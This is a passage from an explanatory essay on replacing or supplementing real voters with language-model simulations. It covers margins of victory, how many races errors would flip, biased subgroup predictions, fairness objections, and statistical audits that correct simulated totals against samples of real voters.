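### The margin of victory

With more than two options, the gap between the leaders' vote shares may not show how many wrong ballots it would take to change the outcome. The margin of victory is a more general measure, which Xia defines in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* as the smallest number of voters who could change the winners by voting differently. A simulation with fewer wrong ballots than this always has the right outcome.

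In the earlier election for mayor, 41 voters ranked the candidates A > B > C, 30 ranked them B > A > C, and 29 ranked them C > B > A. If ties go to the original winner, the margin of victory is:

| Rule | Winner | Margin of victory | Wrong ballots it can always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 6 | 5 |
| Instant runoff | B | 1 | 0 |
| Borda | B | 7 | 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | B | 10 | 9 |

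Under Borda, for example, B leads A by 18 points, and changing one ballot can cut this lead by at most 3. Six changes of that size produce a tie, and a seventh elects A.

A computer can find these numbers quickly for a town with three candidates, but the problem can become hard when there are many. Xia shows that fast methods exist for plurality, Borda, approval voting and Bucklin. For Copeland and maximin, another rule based on pairwise comparisons, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For instant runoff and ranked pairs, it is NP-complete even to decide whether changing a single ballot would be enough.

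The exact margin of victory is usually much easier to calculate in real elections than in the worst case. In *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2015) calculated it for 25 US instant-runoff elections in less than two seconds each. An earlier method had failed on one of them after 12 hours. The newer method starts at the end of the count, with each candidate who could replace the winner, and works backwards through the possible orders of elimination. For each partial order, it calculates a minimum number of ballot changes needed to produce that order, and drops the order if this minimum exceeds the smallest number already found to change the winner.

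The calculation is worth doing because the final round can make an election look much more tolerant of error than it is. In 2011 the Greens won the Australian seat of Balmain by 2,477 votes over the Liberals in the last round, so changing 1,239 ballots there would have reversed the result. But the Greens had beaten Labor by only 775 votes in the round before, and they took the lead only when Labor dropped out, which gave them about 4,600 more votes and the Liberals about 1,400. Changing 388 ballots from the Greens to Labor would have eliminated the Greens instead. That is about 0.9% of the ballots held by the three leading parties, so a simulation would have needed more than 99% accuracy to guarantee the correct winner. Someone looking only at the last round would have estimated about 97%.

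When the exact margin takes too long to calculate, a lower bound on it is enough to guarantee the outcome, since a simulation with fewer errors than the bound also has fewer errors than the margin. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) develops such bounds for ranked elections with several seats. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows that a small sample of votes gives quite accurate estimates of the margin for many common voting rules.

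Whether a larger electorate can tolerate the same error rate as a smaller one depends on how evenly it is divided. Xia considers voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, in which every ranking is possible. In a large electorate of this kind, the margin of victory is nearly always either a fixed share of the n ballots or around √n ballots. It is around √n when the electorate is evenly balanced, as with the coin-tossing voters discussed earlier, so the tolerable error rate falls as such an electorate grows.

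### How many decisions would be wrong

A simulation used for many votes will get some of them wrong, and the number depends on how many are close. In the 2024 elections for the US House of Representatives, six of the 435 races had a margin below 1 point, 32 were between 1 and 5 points, and 30 were between 5 and 10, according to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*. The number of close races is fairly stable. According to Ballotpedia's *Election results, 2022*, margins of 5 points or less decided 45 House races in 2018, 37 in 2020 and 40 in 2022.

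The expected number of wrong winners is the sum of the flip risks,

Σ Φ(−mᵢ/σ), summed over all races i.

The table applies this to the 68 closest races of 2024, assuming errors centred on zero and margins spread evenly within each band.

| Typical error in the margin | Wrong among 6 races under 1 point | Wrong among 32 races from 1 to 5 points | Wrong among 30 races from 5 to 10 points | Total |
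|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| 2.4 points | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| 5 points | 2.8 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 8.3 points | 2.9 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 20.0 |

The other 367 races would add a few more wrong calls at the largest error, since a 15-point race would still flip about 4% of the time. Even so, a simulation with an 8.3-point error would predict roughly 95% of House winners correctly, mainly because most districts are safe for one party.

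The same error would change the winner of more races in state legislatures. Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2024 state legislative elections* counts 803 seats won by 10 points or less. If their margins are spread like those of the close House races, about 240 of these seats would go to the wrong candidate.

A few wrong seats can change who governs. The Democrats were three seats short of a House majority in 2024, and the three closest Republican wins had a combined margin of 7,309 votes. Moving about 3,660 ballots in those districts, or 0.0025% of all ballots cast, would have given the Democrats control. That number of ballots is the margin of victory for the House as a whole. No simulation's accuracy alone could guarantee the correct result in an election this close.

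Errors that districts share do not change the expected number of wrongly called seats, as long as the risk in each race stays the same, but they make it more likely that those seats all go to one party. In the 2024 simulation by Duan and colleagues, all four wrongly called states went to Harris instead of Trump. In the House, wrong calls in opposite directions could offset each other and leave the majority unchanged. But an error of 10 points toward the Republicans in every margin would have flipped 43 Democratic seats, and the same error toward the Democrats would have flipped 25 Republican seats.

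### Replacing only some of the voters

A town can reduce its exposure to errors by simulating only some of the ballots, for example those of people who don't vote. If a fraction f of all ballots is simulated and a fraction e of those is wrong, only a fraction f × e of the total is wrong. The worst-case condition becomes

f × e < m/2.

If 15% of simulated ballots are wrong, a 4-point margin cannot flip as long as fewer than 13% of all ballots are simulated. If fewer than 2% are simulated, it cannot flip even if every simulated ballot is wrong. The typical error in the overall margin also shrinks in proportion to the share of ballots simulated. An 8.3-point error in the margin among simulated voters becomes 2.4 points overall when they cast 29% of the ballots, which keeps the risk of flipping a 4-point race at 5%.

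This calculation can fail if the simulated voters are not a random selection. If the town replaced a random 20% of its voters with simulations and Claude's share error among them was 3.1 points, as it was for all voters in 2020, the total would be off by about 0.6 points. But among voters with no more than a high school education, Claude put the Democrat's share 10.8 points too low. If the replaced 20% all came from this group, the Democrat's total share would be about 2.2 points too low, which is enough to flip a race the Democrat won by 4 points. In a full simulation, errors about more educated voters partly offset this one, but here those voters are not simulated.

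The error can be even larger in narrower groups. When Qi and colleagues divided racial groups by gender, Claude's largest group error rose to between 14 and 18 points in each election. Smaller groups give noisier figures, so the researchers shuffled the gender labels to see how much of the increase came from group size alone. The real groups had significantly larger errors than the shuffled ones in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020.

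Leaving abstainers out is also an error if the aim is to find out what the whole town wants. Suppose 20% of the town abstains, and 55% of the abstainers would vote "yes", compared with 51% of everyone else. Without the abstainers, the "yes" share is 0.8 points too low. Adding simulated ballots for them brings the total closer to the truth only if the simulated "yes" share among abstainers is off by less than 4 points, the real gap between the two groups. An error of 10.8 points would make the result worse than leaving them out. Simulated ballots are therefore most useful for groups that differ a lot from the people who vote and that the model predicts well.

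Under ranked-choice voting, even a few simulated ballots can decide the result by changing who is eliminated first. A version of Blom and colleagues' method finds the smallest number of added ballots that could change the winner. They designed it for lost or spoiled ballots, but it works equally well for simulated ones. If a town adds fewer simulated ballots than this number, no error in them can change the winner.

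### Does a flip in a close vote matter?

In a close vote, nearly as many people prefer the loser as the winner. If everyone gains one unit when their side wins, flipping a 52 to 48 vote of 100 people satisfies 48 of them instead of 52, a loss of 4 units, which equals the margin. Flips are most likely in close votes, where the loss is smallest, and unlikely in lopsided ones.

The expected loss per 100 voters is the margin times the flip risk, or m × Φ(−m/σ), where m is the margin and σ is the typical error, both in points. With a typical error of 8.3 points, the expected loss is about 0.5 units in a 1-point race, 1.4 in a 6-point race and 0.2 in a 20-point race. It is never more than about 0.17σ, so halving the error halves the largest expected loss, even though the winner of any single vote either changes or doesn't.

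This calculation assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) begins with an example in which fifty people gain 1 unit each if option a wins, and fifty others gain 100 units each if option b wins. The vote is tied and the tie-break picks a, although b would produce a hundred times as much benefit. A voting rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's. It has no upper limit for any rule that uses only rankings and involves no randomness, because rankings don't show how much each person stands to gain.

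Flanigan and colleagues show that a limit exists if voters are public-spirited, meaning that they also consider what is good for everyone. In their model, voter i ranks the options by

(1 − γᵢ) × own benefit + γᵢ × average benefit to all voters.

They then let voters make mistakes. Each voter may overestimate their own benefit by a factor of up to δ and the average benefit by a factor of up to η. They may also be more public-spirited about some options than about others. If a fraction q of voters ranks the winner above the best option, and γ is the smallest weight that any voter gives to the common good, then

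(benefit of the best option) / (benefit of the winner) ≤ δ(1 − γ)/(γq) + η/γ.

Under majority rule with two options, q is at least one half. If every voter gives equal weight to themselves and to everyone (γ = 0.5), the limit is 4 without mistakes about benefits, 4.4 when those mistakes reach 10%, and 4.8 when they reach 20%. A tiny mistake can change the winner, but the guaranteed minimum benefit falls gradually as mistakes grow.

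The result limits how bad the winner can be, but it supports simulated voting less than it may appear to, because a flip can still replace the best option with one worth a quarter as much. The limit also depends heavily on public spirit. It rises to 28 if the least public-spirited voter has a γ of 0.1, and disappears as γ approaches zero. A separate theorem allows almost half of the voters to be entirely selfish, but its limit is looser.

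The errors assumed in the theorem also differ from ballot errors because they are limited in size, so they reverse a vote only when the voter's values for the two options are fairly close. A language model that predicts Ruth's vote from her age and her car may get it wrong even if she strongly prefers one option. The theorem gives a reasonable picture of simulated voting if the model's errors fall mostly on people who are nearly indifferent, but not if they fall on people with strong personal reasons to differ from their group.

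A flip in a close vote can still do a lot of harm if some voters have much more at stake than others. Suppose the car ban wins by 5,200 votes to 4,800, and 200 of its supporters have asthma and live on the high street. If the ban is worth 50 units to each of them and the outcome matters 1 unit to everyone else, a flip reduces the total benefit by 10,200 units, compared with 400 if everyone had 1 unit at stake. A flip could also be an improvement if the people with the most at stake were on the losing side, as in the tied vote between a and b.

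Over repeated votes, simulation errors may also make the same people lose each time. Suppose a town decides 40 questions by simulated vote, each with a real margin of 4 points, and that cyclists and drivers should each win 20 of them. With a typical error of 8.3 points and no lean toward either group, about 13 results are wrong, but each group loses about as many votes by mistake as it wins. If the simulation instead leans 5 points against the cyclists while the typical error stays at 8.3, about 13 results are still wrong, but the cyclists wrongly lose 11 votes and wrongly win 2. They win about 11 of the 40 questions instead of 20.

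Biases of this kind are plausible, because both models in Qi and colleagues' study misjudged men and less educated voters in the same direction in all three elections. Errors about other groups offset part of the effect on the totals. A tolerance that limits only the number of wrong decisions would not protect groups that are misjudged in this way.

### The objection from fair procedure

All these tolerances rest on the assumption that a simulated vote is acceptable if it is accurate enough. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reject that assumption. They think current models are too unreliable to represent voters, but they set this aside and ask what would be wrong even with representatives that worked well.

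Lazar and Manuali's main concern is why the losers of a vote should accept the result. People with opposing interests can live together partly because a vote gives the losing side a reason to accept defeat. Anyone can understand a majority vote, watch the count and see that they lost. Lazar and Manuali argue that a procedure for settling such conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that a majority vote with constitutional protection for basic rights and persistent minorities meets these conditions. Language models do not meet them now, and arguably never will.

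They add that people would lose something even if every prediction were right. Citizens develop civic virtue by taking part in politics, and they can't develop it through a proxy. They also change their minds when they argue with people who disagree, whereas a model trained on an earlier survey treats their preferences as fixed. Simulated voters who deliberate with each other, as in Leike's proposal, might change their positions, but the real people would not have taken part in the discussion.

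The transparency objection applies more strongly to some uses of language models than to others. Lazar and Manuali develop it for systems in which a model writes the group's final statement, so that nobody can reproduce the step from opinions to outcome. They then apply it to simulated voters with little further argument. But a town could count simulated ballots by ordinary majority rule, publish the totals and let anyone repeat the count. Nobody could fully explain, however, why the model gave Ruth a "no". Letting Ruth see and correct her ballot would answer part of the objection, though people who never check would still have votes they did not choose.

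The objection also depends on what the simulation is for, and it doesn't apply to a simulated poll, because a poll doesn't decide anything. Lazar and Manuali accept that equality and public control matter much less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the coercive power of the state, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. They also concede that AI representatives might follow voters' preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running.

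Simulating only the abstainers does not avoid the problem. If the simulated ballots are too few to change the winner, the losers can't blame them, but the town didn't need them to choose the winner. If they do change the winner, the losing side can reply that it won among the people who actually voted.

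## Checking a simulated vote against a small sample of real voters

Whether a simulated vote is accurate enough depends on how far its total is from the real one, which a town can't determine from the simulated ballots alone. The town can estimate this gap by asking a random sample of its real voters to vote, then comparing their ballots with the ones the model predicted for them. It can also use the estimate to correct the simulated total, which can help identify the real winner even when the simulation got it wrong.

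### Correcting the simulated total

Suppose the town is choosing between two candidates for mayor, A and B. The audit has five steps.

1. Simulate a ballot for every voter and store the results before collecting any real ballots.
2. Draw a random sample from the full list of voters. This is the audit sample.
3. Ask these people to vote, with the same question and options that the model had.
4. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and subtract each person's simulated ballot from their real one. The difference is 0 if the model was right, 1 if it missed a vote for A, and −1 if it gave A a vote that really went to B.
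5. Add the average difference to A's simulated share.

The audited voters give up some secrecy, because the auditor has to know whose ballot is whose. The model also must not learn from their ballots, a condition that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) assumes. Otherwise the model could make fewer mistakes about audited voters than about everyone else, and the correction would be too small.

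With N voters in the town, n of them in the audit sample, real ballots Yᵢ and simulated ballots fᵢ, the steps amount to

corrected share = (1/N) Σ fᵢ over all voters + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over audited voters.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) links it to the difference estimator, a much older tool in survey research.

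The corrected share is right on average, however biased the model is. Because the audit sample is random, its mean difference between real and simulated votes is on average the same as the whole town's, which is A's real share minus A's simulated share. Adding that difference to A's simulated share gives A's real share. This holds even if the model gives every vote to A.

In the earlier mayoral election with 10,000 voters, A had 52% of the real vote but only 49.2% in the simulation, which therefore elected B, because the model misjudged 10% of A's supporters and 5% of B's. An audit comparing the real and simulated votes of 1,000 voters would find about 52 who vote for A but have a simulated ballot for B, and about 24 with the opposite error. The simulation therefore undercounts A by about 28 votes in 1,000, or 2.8 points, and correcting for this brings A back to 52%. With 95% one-sided confidence,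 A's corrected share is above about 50.6%, which is enough to conclude that A won. A poll of the same 1,000 people without the simulation could only show that A's share is above about 49.4%, which would leave the winner uncertain.

The audit corrects the total but not the individual ballots, so if Ruth's simulated ballot was wrong, it stays wrong. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) makes the same point about corrected surveys in general, where the guarantee covers the corrected estimate but not the simulated answers behind it.

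### How many voters to audit

The precision of the correction depends on how much the differences vary between voters. If a fraction e of the simulated ballots is wrong, the squared difference is 1 for those voters and 0 for everyone else, so its average is e. Subtracting the square of the average difference, d, gives the variance:

Var(Y − f) = e − d².

The variance of the corrected share is (e − d²)/n, as long as the audit covers only a small part of the electorate. For a poll without a simulation, p(1 − p) replaces e − d², where p is the leader's real share. A one-sided model doesn't require a larger audit than a balanced one with the same accuracy, because its lean raises d, which slightly lowers the variance.

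To confirm the winner with 95% one-sided confidence, 1.645 standard deviations must fit between p and one half, so

n = variance × (1.645 / (p − 1/2))².

The table assumes that 85% of simulated ballots are right and that the errors balance. The last column accounts for the added precision of an audit in a small town, where it covers much of the electorate.

| Real result | Poll only, large electorate | Audit, large electorate | Audit, town of 10,000 |
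|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 65 | 41 | 40 |
| 55 to 45 | 270 | 160 | 160 |
| 52 to 48 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 920 |
| 50.5 to 49.5 | 27,000 | 16,000 | 6,200 |
| 50.05 to 49.95 | 2.7 million | 1.6 million | 9,940 |

When the margin shrinks to a quarter of its size, the required sample grows sixteenfold, with or without the simulation. In the last row, the candidates are 10 votes apart in a town of 10,000, and the town would have to poll all but about 60 of its voters. The simulation most reduces the number of people who need to be polled when the vote is moderately close, because a lopsided vote needs only a tiny poll anyway and the closest votes require polling nearly everyone.

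These sample sizes are also too small to confirm the winner reliably. They make the margin of error equal to the leader's distance from 50%, so the audit succeeds only about half the time. For a 90% chance of confirming a 52 to 48 result, the town would need to audit about 3,200 voters, or 5,300 without the simulation.

A poor simulation can even make the estimate worse. If only 70% of its ballots are right, the variance is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for a plain poll, and the audit in a 52 to 48 vote grows to about 2,000 people. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, describe a remedy called power tuning, which multiplies the simulated ballots by a number λ:

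corrected share = audited voters' real share + λ × (simulated share of all voters − simulated share of audited voters).

With λ = 1 this is the same as the formula above, and with λ = 0 it is an ordinary poll. The best λ is the covariance of real and simulated ballots divided by the variance of the simulated ones. The variance of the estimate is then

p(1 − p)(1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated ballots. At 85% accuracy, ρ is about 0.7 and the audit needs about 860 people instead of 1,000. At 70% accuracy it needs about 1,400, which is now better than a poll. The auditor has to estimate λ from the audit sample, so in practice the savings are a little less certain.

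The formula also shows why accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a simulation is. Suppose 85% of people vote "yes" and the model predicts "yes" for everyone. It gets 85% of ballots right, but its predictions have no correlation with how people vote, so the audit needs as many people as an ordinary poll.

### What the correction gains in real surveys

Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions, 37 about opinions and 46 about health, from two large US surveys. They predicted each person's answer from traits such as age, race, education, job and income. They then made the same predictions for more than three million people in the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey that covers these traits but not the 83 questions. The table shows how many more respondents an ordinary survey would need to be as precise as the corrected one.

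| Source of the predictions | Health questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Conventional model trained on the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

These gains are far smaller than in the mayoral example, where a tuned audit of 860 people was as good as a poll of 1,700, mainly because the traits explain little of the variation in the answers. If predictions explain a share R² of the variance, a survey of n people is as precise as an ordinary survey of n/(1 − R²), so a gain of 7 to 12% corresponds to an R² of only about 0.07 to 0.11. A simulation that gets 85% of ballots right in a close two-party vote has an R² of about 0.49.

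So the town's savings depend on what it knows about the people it hasn't asked. Qi and colleagues reached 85% with profiles that included each voter's ideology, which few towns have on file for everyone. With only age, address and occupation, the gain would probably be closer to Wei and Zhu's. Even then, some questions are easier. The gain was 21 to 23% for marijuana legalization, home ownership and two others, and about 35% for self-rated health.

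Language models have an advantage when no earlier answers exist to train a conventional model. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. A town voting on a new question has no earlier answers, but an audit of 1,000 people would provide enough answers to train a competitive model. To keep the correction valid, the researcher splits the audit sample into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

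*Probable but Not Valid* reports worse results for individual predictions. None of the models it tested predicted a person's answer better than the frequencies of other people's answers did. A simulation like that might barely reduce the number of real voters an auditor needs to sample.

A town that plans several votes could also use past audits to decide how many people to ask about each question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier questions with both human and simulated answers to predict how much variance will remain after correction, so that questions with more remaining variance get more respondents. Emmenegger and colleagues instead use past answers to improve the predictions before correcting them. They prove that this beats power tuning in large samples only if the relationship between predictions and real answers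 is curved. That relationship can't be curved if simulated ballots record only "yes" or "no", so a town would have to keep the model's probabilities to benefit.

### Adding simulated answers to a very small sample

With only 10 or 50 real answers, the average difference is too noisy to be much use. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, take another approach. They mix simulated answers in with the real ones and limit their influence, so that the model's bias can't do much damage. If each of k simulated answers has weight λ, the estimate is

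(sum of real answers + λ × sum of simulated answers) / (n + λk).

The method finds safe values of k and λ using past questions that many people have answered. For each combination, it checks how often the resulting confidence interval contains a narrower range that very likely includes the true average, and it keeps the combinations that succeed often enough.

A test of this method used 235 questions from the World Values Survey and up to 200 simulated answers per question, using GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. With 10 or 30 real answers, the intervals were 42 to 53% narrower than with real answers alone, and with 50 they were 34 to 44% narrower. The intervals still contained the true average more than 90% of the time, as intended.

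The intervals are very wide to begin with, however. Under the formula Huang and Wang use, an interval based on 50 real answers extends at least 0.35 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1. That is more than 17 percentage points each way in a yes-or-no vote, so even an interval 44% narrower couldn't settle a 52 to 48 vote. The 90% figure also holds only on average across questions, so the intervals could fail on a town's most controversial votes if the model gets those most wrong.

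### When to stop, and when to hold a real vote

A town that doesn't know the margin in advance can't calculate the right sample size. It could audit people in batches until the result is clear, but recomputing a 95% interval after each batch and stopping as soon as one shows a clear winner would raise the risk of confirming the wrong winner, because each check adds another chance of being misled by sampling error.

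Election officials have the same problem when they check machine counts against paper ballots, and risk-limiting audits are designed to solve it. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported winner is wrong. For a candidate who reportedly got 60% of the vote, an audit with a 10% risk limit works like this:

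1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. Multiply the score by 1.18 if the ballot is for the reported winner and by 0.82 if it is for anyone else.
3. Stop and confirm the winner if the score rises above 9.9.
4. Count every ballot by hand if the score falls below 0.011. Otherwise draw another ballot.

The multipliers are 2 × 0.59 and 2 × 0.41, where 59% is the winner's reported share minus a one-point allowance. The score therefore measures how much better the ballots fit a 59% share for the winner than a tie. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to stop the audit. On average, the audit examines 120 ballots if the winner really has 60%, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%.

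A town could use the same procedure for a simulated vote by drawing voters instead of ballots and holding a full human vote instead of a hand count. The procedure uses the simulation only to identify the likely winner and set the multipliers, so it needs as many people as an audit of a real election.

Auditors of real elections can save work by comparing each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. According to Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, halving the margin then only doubles the sample, whereas it quadruples the sample when auditors look at the paper ballots alone. But this saving depends on the machines making very few errors. In Lindeman and Stark's version, the audit of a two-candidate race can stop once

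n ≥ (4.8 + 7 × ballots wrongly recorded for the winner − 6.2 × ballots wrongly recorded for the loser) / margin.

With a 4-point margin and no errors, auditing 120 ballots is enough. But a language model might get 15% of ballots wrong, equally often in each direction. Every 100 audited voters would then include on average 7.5 errors of each kind, and these 15 errors would raise the required sample by about 160 people. The required sample would grow faster than the audit, so the town would usually have to hold a full vote even though the simulated winner is right. At this error rate, the rule works only for margins above about 6 points.

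*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for auditing company accounts that is a better model for checking simulated votes. An auditor checks transactions one at a time and uses an AI system's predictions to narrow the estimate of how much money the accounts misstate. The confidence intervals remain valid however often the auditor looks at them. If the predictions turn out to be useless, the method reduces their weight toward zero, much as power tuning does. In a vote, the method would let the town stop sampling voters early if the simulation is good, without trusting the simulation in advance.

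With any method, the rule for expanding the audit matters more than the size of the first sample. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that an audit can control the risk with any starting size, provided that the auditors measure the evidence properly and keep going while it is weak, up to a full count. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) suggests setting a maximum sample size that triggers the full count. The first sample mainly affects how soon the audit can end. For the 2016 US presidential election, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates that a first sample would need 94 ballots in Alabama, where the margin was almost 29 points, and 5,204 in Arizona, where it was under 4, to have a 90% chance of being enough to end the audit.

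A full count takes much more work for a simulated vote than for a real one. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that all such audits assume a stored record of the ballots that is complete and accurate enough that a full count would give the right winner. A simulated vote has no such record, so to do a full count, the town would have to hold the election that the simulation was supposed to replace, and some people would not take part.

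### What an audit can't fix

An audit's biggest weakness is that some people don't answer it. Suppose "yes" really leads by 52 to 48, the simulation also gives "yes" 52%, and 15% of its ballots are wrong, equally often in each direction. If 40% of "yes" voters answer the audit but 60% of "no" voters do, the corrected share for "yes" is about 49%, so "no" wrongly wins. A plain poll with the same response rates would give "yes" only 42%, because it has no information about the people who didn't answer. Inviting more people doesn't fix this error in either method as long as the two sides answer at different rates.

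Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested what researchers can do about this by taking real survey answers with matching simulated ones, hiding some of the real answers and trying to recover the overall average. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded traits such as age, they could give extra weight to the kinds of people whose answers were hidden more often. Their estimates of how warmly Americans feel about the two parties were off by less than 0.03 points on a 100-point scale. When the chance depended on the answer itself, the estimates were off by 5 to 6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true average.

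This weighting requires a list of everyone the researchers invited, including those who didn't answer. A town with a voter roll has such a list, but a company that buys a ready-made panel of respondents usually doesn't. Even with a list, researchers can't tell whether people didn't answer because of how they would have voted.

An audit is also less precise for small groups. An audit of 1,000 voters includes about 50 people from a group that makes up 5% of the town, so the group's corrected share has a margin of error of about 9 points. The correction for the whole town can't replace a separate one for the group, because the model's errors can differ between groups. Tigre and Souto cite *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, in which a correction for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White people by 45% but increased it for women by 59%. A town where each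 ward elects its own councillor therefore needs a separate audit for each ward.

Tigre and Souto argue that an audit applies only to one kind of question, one population, one version of the model and prompt, and one point in time. A town can't audit its first simulated vote and reuse the correction for the next ten. They also decline to name a minimum number of real respondents, because the number needed depends on how many people answer, how much opinions vary and which groups matter.

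Finally, the correction works on averages, and some voting rules depend on more than one average or on none. If a large electorate voted in the same proportions as in the earlier ranked election between A, B and C, which B won, a poll of about 80 people would be enough to confirm that B beats A head to head, because the lead is 18 points. Instant runoff also requires confirming that B has more first choices than C, which would take about 16,000 people because that lead is 1 point. Simulated ballots can reduce both sample sizes, because each lead is an average over voters, but they can't increase the 1-point lead. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) tests audits designed for this rule, which continue until they confirm the winner or have checked every ballot.

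Equal shares is even harder to check, because correcting every project's total doesn't guarantee the right winners. The town could run the rule on the audited ballots alone, but that would be a small real vote that doesn't use the simulation.

### Tests that need few real voters

Researchers can rule out some simulations before they recruit anyone. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine language models rate, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The models answered as men, as women and as the average person.

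If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the overall average must fall between 2 and 4. Neumann and colleagues checked whether the models' ratings met this condition in 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The overall average fell between the two groups' averages for at least 80% of claims in only 12 combinations. A stricter test required one fixed mix of men and women to explain the averages for every claim in a topic, and only 19 of the 96 combinations passed.

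These tests are useful when a model describes public opinion directly. They can't catch any errors in a simulated electorate, because the overall result comes from adding up the ballots. It therefore always lies between the results for men and women, even if every ballot is wrong.

Another of their tests, which does work for simulated electorates, checks whether groups differ where people who know the subject expect them to. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless but differ on claims about abortion. No model got both right. GPT-4 showed no gap between men and women on either kind of claim, while GPT-4.1 showed a gap on both. Training a GPT-3.5 model on human ratings of 40 claims corrected the gaps between groups but did not make its averages more consistent.

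Neumann and colleagues treat a pass as a reason to test a method further, not as evidence that it is accurate. A model that adds 5 points to the "yes" share in every group would pass all of these tests and could still predict the wrong outcome.

Comparing several models has the same limit. In Tigre and Souto's data on feelings toward the Democratic Party, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B all correctly ranked Democrats as warmest, then independents, then Republicans. But Democrats' real average was 73 out of 100, while the three models' averages were 90, 84 and 55, respectively. The models' agreement on the order didn't show which average was closest, so data from real people was needed to find out.
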